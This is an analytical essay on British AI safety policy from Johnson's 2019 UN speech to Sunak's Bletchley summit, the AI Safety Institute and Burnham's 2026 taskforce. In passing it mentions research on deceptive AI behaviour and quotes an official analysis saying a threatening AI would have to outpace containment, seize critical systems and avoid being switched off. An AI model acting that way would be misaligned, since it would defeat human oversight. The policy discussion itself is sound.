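According to Hogarth's second report (2023), by 30 October the research team had tripled in capacity and the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, working on biological and cyber risks and on deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Six months after the government announced a fund for British AI in public services, its researchers were preparing to present work on these risks to foreign governments.

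### The speech of 26 October

Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger at the Royal Society in London a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help terrorists and criminals. He added that humanity might lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted the statement on extinction, then told people not to lose sleep over the risk, because experts disagreed and some thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had to act when the consequences would be so serious and so many of AI's own developers were worried.

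The government published its analysis of the risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. The Government Office for Science was about as cautious as the prime minister. The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) quotes its finding that many experts saw an existential threat as a risk "with very low likelihood and few plausible routes". To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace efforts to contain it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. But AI was so hard to predict that officials thought there was too little evidence to rule this out.

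Sunak proposed testing AI systems without regulating the companies that made them. He announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models for risks from bias to loss of control, and said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. This was a fair question in 2023, because researchers disagreed about how foundation models worked and what they could do. But he had just said that companies were competing to build the best models fastest and that nobody should rely on them to check their own work. Without the power to demand access to models, the institute would still depend on those companies' cooperation to test them.

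### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported on 19 October, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, that Sunak was pressing other countries to state in writing that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* of 1 November 2023, the participants recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They said the risks could come from misuse or problems of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

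Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the Declaration, including the United States, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and China. Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, according to Ritchie and colleagues, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean far less. Agreement this broad meant that the Declaration bound nobody to anything specific. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again in 2024. They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which was the language of the British white paper.

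The next day, a smaller group reached a more practical agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union, ten countries (not including China) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security and society, before and after release. Governments planned to invest in their own ability to run tests and to share results where they safely could.

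In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak called this a "landmark agreement" and said governments and companies would test new models before release. The written text is weaker. It refers to shared responsibilities and plans, but sets no standard that a model must meet and does not require a company to hold back a model that tests badly. The companies did accept that governments had a part in testing their products. Biden went further that week with an executive order requiring American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report training runs and safety tests to the government.

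The participants also agreed to a scientific report on frontier AI, led by Bengio and inspired by the UN's climate panel, and to further summits in South Korea and France. Gill judged that two weeks earlier this package would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes".

### The AI Safety Institute

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. Ritchie and colleagues quote its purpose as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. techUK's *First progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists its three priorities as testing advanced models, basic research on safety and sharing information. Its first task was to have tests ready for the models companies would release in 2024. It had £100 million, far more than its American and European counterparts.

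The AI Safety Institute grew quickly. After nearly a year of work, it had more than 30 technical researchers, Hogarth wrote in its *Fourth progress report* (2024). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but this one moved as fast as a start-up. Clark's company had chosen to cooperate, however, and the institute could not compel a company that refused.

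As soon as governments had published the Bletchley Declaration, Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned of grave dangers and then declined to rush into dealing with them. Kyle wanted binding requirements on the companies building powerful AI. In February 2024 the government accepted that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose systems, but it proposed none at the time. Sunak lost the general election that July without having introduced any.

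Labour kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days set up an AI Taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce's job is to direct the government's AI strategy, transform public services and promote growth. This is closer to the plan of April 2023 than to Hogarth's. The government also moved responsibility for the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, the central department that houses the new Taskforce. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) says the institute still tests the most powerful models before release and was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos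 models. The institute also brings together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the scientific report agreed at Bletchley.

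## Did Johnson's record lead to Bletchley?

Hardly anyone seems to have argued that Johnson's 2019 speech foreshadowed Sunak's turn to AI safety. OnRecord's *Boris Johnson on Artificial Intelligence*, an anonymous and undated profile, comes closest, but by mistake. It says Johnson warned the UN of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and runaway machines, and mentioned plans for a safety research institute and an AI body like the UN's climate panel. Johnson said none of this in 2019 apart from a line about terminators, whereas Sunak said all of it in his speech on 26 October 2023. The profile also quotes an interview from October 2025, so it was written long after Bletchley and probably confuses the two speeches.

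Gill and Shepley (2023), two researchers at the Institute for Government, made a more careful case for continuity in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*. They wrote that the government had been "alive to the development of AI for some time" and pointed to official guidance on using AI in the public sector, which is very different from a warning at the UN.

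James Heale (2023), a journalist at *The Spectator*, saw a break between the two men in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, calling Sunak's speech "a world away" from Johnson's "boosterism". His short article compared their styles and did not mention Johnson's 2019 speech, which only half fits that description. Johnson ended that speech optimistically, but he began it more gloomily than Sunak, who told people not to lose sleep.

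The foreshadowing claim is therefore a hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. It could mean that the speeches were alike, that Sunak took over policies and people from Johnson, or that Johnson's speech helped cause the decisions of 2023. These claims need separate tests, because two speeches can be alike without one leading to the other.

### How alike were the two speeches?

| | Johnson, 24 September 2019 | Sunak, 26 October 2023 |
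|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Surveillance, censorship, control of personal data, unfair decisions by algorithm | Chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, loss of control of AI |
| Whose fault | Governments "caught unawares" by the internet; authoritarian states; people who design technology without openness | Terrorists and criminals; companies that race to build models and are alone in testing them |
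| Remedy | Global principles based on human rights; a louder voice in standards bodies | Government testing, an AI Safety Institute, an international statement on risk, a scientific panel |
| Money | None | £100 million for the Taskforce, and much more for computing |
| Countries invited | Every member of the UN | The countries most advanced in using AI, including China |

The strongest argument that Johnson and Sunak held similar views starts with their warnings about human control. Johnson said that people had always had the advantage over their tools and might now be losing it, and Sunak said humanity could lose control of AI completely. On its own, Johnson's claim was bolder, because he said the digital age was different from steam, aviation and the atomic age, while Sunak grouped AI with the industrial revolution, electricity and the internet.

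The two speeches also make similar points. Both men said private companies were making choices that should concern the public. Both wanted countries to act together, and both offered Britain as host, citing its technology industry. Johnson called himself "profoundly optimistic" about technology and Sunak "unashamedly optimistic". Their examples of its benefits also overlap. Johnson told the UN about a phone app that helps blind people find their way, and Sunak had spent that morning at an eye hospital where researchers were using AI to diagnose blindness.

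Johnson and Sunak had much less in common on the dangers. Johnson's worry about control was mostly about who holds people's data, and he said nothing about terrorists or weapons. Sunak did not mention surveillance, privacy or the ownership of data. Johnson had asked how anyone could plead with an algorithm, while Sunak listed pursuing benefit fraudsters and speeding up paperwork for benefits tribunals among the ways government was becoming more productive.

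Dowden's speech at the UN in September 2023 is useful for comparing Johnson's record with Bletchley, because Dowden addressed the same assembly as Johnson. Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, gave a single clause to Johnson's main theme, states "suppressing their peoples", and far more time to misuse, accidents and AI whose aims differ from those of humans. He expected some listeners to dismiss this as science fiction and answered them with the experts' statement on extinction, whereas Johnson had used the image of a terminator when he turned to AI in 2019.

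Enough was known in 2019 for Johnson to have given a speech closer to Sunak's. That February, OpenAI had declined to release its language model GPT-2 to the public because it feared the model would make fakes easy to produce, according to UnHerd (2023). When the *Daily Mirror* asked seven experts what Johnson should do as prime minister, Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, told him to forget the Terminator and worry about "powerful tools in the hands of terrorists and criminals". Johnson still used the Terminator in his speech, while Sunak put the danger Belfield described near the top of his own four years later.

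The speeches also differ on money. Johnson pledged none, while Sunak claimed that his £100 million for the Taskforce was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. But the Taskforce accounts for under 3 per cent of the funding Sunak mentioned, which also included almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers and another £100 million for AI in medicine. Safety researchers could, however, use some of the computing power.

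Johnson and Sunak issued different invitations, but both their governments planned meetings for "like-minded" countries only. Johnson invited the whole UN, but two years later the Future Tech Forum brought together only like-minded democracies. Sunak invited China and defended the decision, but his government also planned a session without it for the summit's most practical business, which made that part of Bletchley closer to the Forum than to either prime minister's invitation. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, explained the separate session to MPs a week after Bletchley, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence: Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). He said the government had always intended a "like-mindeds-only" meeting on testing, because this was intrusive work for countries that already cooperated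 on security. He also saw little point in a joint regime because, he said, Chinese AI companies had no customers abroad and Western ones had none in China.

The remaining link is a similarity in how British prime ministers talk about technology. Andy Burnham is a third example. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that nations must come together behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI. His words, published in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), are closer to Sunak's worry than anything in Johnson's speech. A prime minister who hears that humans may lose control of machines will probably call for international action and offer British leadership, whatever his predecessors said, so similar phrases are weak evidence that one speech drew on another.

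### What did Sunak take over from Johnson?

Johnson's government influenced Sunak's AI policy most clearly through the Vaccine Taskforce, which it set up in 2020 to secure Covid vaccines. It brought in Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to lead the unit. Heale and Phillips both describe the unit as the model for the AI Taskforce. Sunak copied its main features: an investor from outside the civil service in charge, access to the prime minister and freedom to move quickly.

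Phillips's experience in 2020 helps explain the appeal. In Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, an interview about his time in No 10, he said he and others saw in April 2020 that quick, less sensitive Covid tests could be more useful than slow, accurate ones. They didn't win the argument until July, he said, because the officials who could change the policy lacked the scientific knowledge to judge it. The government then gave the work to the existing testing bureaucracy, which he thought was a mistake. He concluded that a government attempting something outside the consensus should hire a team for it. Frontier AI safety fitted that description in 2023, when Hogarth found only one specialist in the department.

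But the taskforce model suited AI safety poorly in other ways. Phillips pointed out that everyone knew the Vaccine Taskforce's goal was to roll out a vaccine, and everyone felt the urgency. Governments did not agree in 2023 that AI was a big risk, let alone that they needed to regulate it. Bingham's team could also tell when it had succeeded, whereas Hogarth's could test an AI model, find nothing alarming, and still not know whether the model was safe or the tests were poor.

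The two units also had different bargaining positions. Bingham could offer vaccine companies the government orders they wanted. AI companies could sell their models to the public without the Taskforce's help, and Phillips wrote that they preferred to evaluate themselves with partners they chose. He feared "regulatory capture", in which companies in effect write the rules meant to restrain them. The vaccine model had suited the Taskforce's original job of buying AI for public services better than it suited safety research, which needed more than money to succeed.

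Burnham's government has since copied the vaccine model again. Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* reported in July 2026 that the new AI Taskforce aims to repeat the success of the vaccine unit, which it said Vallance had led. Phillips more precisely describes Vallance as "instrumental" in setting up the unit and says Bingham led it.

Sunak also inherited Johnson's light-touch approach to regulation. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a meeting of experts and officials, described the white paper of March 2023 as following on from Johnson's National AI Strategy. Its chronology of government action runs from the Industrial Strategy of 2017 to the 2021 strategy, the white paper and Bletchley, and has no entry for the 2019 speech. In August 2023 a committee of MPs warned that the white paper's approach was already falling behind the pace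 of AI and asked for a focused AI bill. The King's Speech that autumn, which set out the government's plans for legislation, made only a minor reference to AI. This approach left Sunak with only voluntary testing to offer at Bletchley.

Sunak's other inheritances were smaller. Britain had helped create the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, according to UnHerd, and Dowden named it in 2023 as one of the forums through which Britain would work. The Office for AI moved into Sunak's new technology department, but the AI Council held its last meeting on 21 June 2023, three days after the government named Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce.

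### The people who served both governments

Sunak is the most obvious link between the two governments, since he was Johnson's chancellor from February 2020 to July 2022. But that role hardly shows that he inherited an early concern about AI risk. He ran the Treasury when the government promised to study catastrophic risks from AI but set no budget for the work, so if Johnson's government neglected the subject, Sunak shared the responsibility.

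Dowden was connected with these events for longer than anyone else. He answered MPs' question about Johnson's London summit in 2019, became Johnson's Digital Secretary the following year, and left that job a week before the National AI Strategy came out. He was Sunak's deputy in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit. He could easily have carried an idea from one government to the other, but nothing in his 2023 speech suggests that he did.

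Henry de Zoete was the person most directly involved in the Bletchley summit. Trendall (2026) wrote in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that he had worked closely with Dominic Cummings at the Department for Education and in the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit. He joined the board of the Cabinet Office as a non-executive director in 2020 and became Sunak's main AI adviser in 2023. According to the UK Government's *Henry De Zoete*, he led the work on the summit and on founding the AI Safety Institute, which he now directs. But a non-executive director has only a part-time, advisory role, so his Cabinet Office post does not show that he worked on AI under Johnson.

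Clifford is linked to Johnson's record through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he chaired. ARIA funds risky research with large potential rewards and is modelled on ARPA, the American agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Phillips told Statecraft that Cummings had made a British ARPA one of his four conditions for joining Johnson's government in 2019, and that the Conservatives promised £800 million for it in their manifesto that year. According to TIME, Clifford "helped design" the AI Taskforce in spring 2023. His first brief was about growth, however. The technology news site Sifted described it as a study of how foundation models could support the British economy.

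Vallance belonged to the same circle. As chief scientific adviser he backed Phillips's case for rapid tests, and he later sat on the panels that interviewed ARIA's leaders and then joined its board. Under Sunak he led a review that, according to UnHerd, called for weaker copyright, an issue far removed from the risk of extinction.

Phillips did worry about superintelligent AI, but he had left government by 2023 and was pressing for action from outside. In July 2023 he discussed the existential threat from AI with the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Should we fear AI?* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023). He still heard from Clifford occasionally, though by his account this was about ARIA.

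Alarm about AI in Phillips's team cannot have inspired the UN speech, because he entered No 10 on 15 April 2020, almost seven months after it. He believed he was the first science and technology adviser in the prime minister's Policy Unit. The people around Cummings connected Johnson's government to Sunak's, and they passed on a preference for small expert teams with unusual freedom. But Cummings and Phillips, the two who spoke publicly about AI risk under Johnson, complained of neglect.

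### Did the speech help cause the decisions of 2023?

Nobody involved in 2023 appears to have said that the speech prompted the summit, though someone might have if it had. Sunak did not mention Johnson at the Royal Society. Dowden, who knew more about Johnson's invitation than most ministers, told the UN about "our first ever AI Safety Summit" and did not mention the earlier one.

The government gave a different cause, the release of ChatGPT. The ministerial foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls it "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite whose launch shocked the United States in 1957, and adds that "we were surprised" by the speed of progress. Ministers would probably not have written this if they had thought they were acting on a four-year-old warning.

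Clifford gave MPs the fullest explanation of the summit's timing. He said Sunak decided on it in the summer of 2023, when systems already on sale had abilities that surprised their own makers. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 a year earlier, at a rumoured cost of $60 million, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 built with 10 to 100 times that investment. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. He called this period "the calm before the storm" and wanted governments to meet before the new models were released. This reasoning does not depend on Johnson, who could not have used it in 2019. Phillips likewise wrote that concern about the speed of progress lay behind the Taskforce.

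This silence is not conclusive, because politicians rarely praise their predecessors. Sunak had a particular reason not to praise Johnson, since his own resignation as chancellor in July 2022 had helped force Johnson from office. But Clifford was an entrepreneur two days from the end of a temporary job, and he had no obvious reason to hide any influence from 2019.

The years between Johnson's speech and the release of ChatGPT are better evidence. In that time, more than three years, his warning led to one conference, at which AI safety hardly came up. Six months after ChatGPT appeared, Sunak was discussing existential threats with the heads of AI companies, and within a year he had held a summit. The events of spring 2023 would probably have moved him in the same way even if Johnson had spoken about another subject.

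Sunak did not inherit an unkept promise from Johnson, because Dorries had already presented the Future Tech Forum as the summit Johnson had promised. Johnson's speech may have strengthened the assumption that Britain should host the world's discussions about technology, but Theresa May had claimed a leading role for Britain before him.

Sunak generally gets the credit today. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) calls him the prime minister who created the institute and quotes him still insisting that companies cannot "mark their own homework".

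Johnson has shown more interest in using AI than in who first warned about it. In February 2025 he held a staged conversation with an AI version of Winston Churchill at a government summit in Dubai (Aletihad, *Boris Johnson-Winston Churchill conversation pioneers live AI interaction*, 2025). That October he told the television channel Al Arabiya English that he loved ChatGPT, used it while writing his books and enjoyed being told he was brilliant. The Independent's *Boris Johnson gushes over using ChatGPT while writing books* also quotes him saying that AI could do much of the legal and planning work that had made HS2, a high-speed railway, so expensive. He wanted Britain to use its lead in AI to cut the cost of government.

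He also had a plan for social care. *Internet stunned by ridiculous way Boris Johnson says ‘ChatGPT’* (Herbert, 2025) quotes him imagining an automated system that tells an old woman, "Mrs Miggins, it's time for your pill". In 2019 Johnson had spoken of both terminators and helpful robots, but by 2025 he was talking only about the helpful robots. Neither article quotes him on the dangers of AI or on his UN speech, and he does not appear to have claimed any credit for Bletchley.
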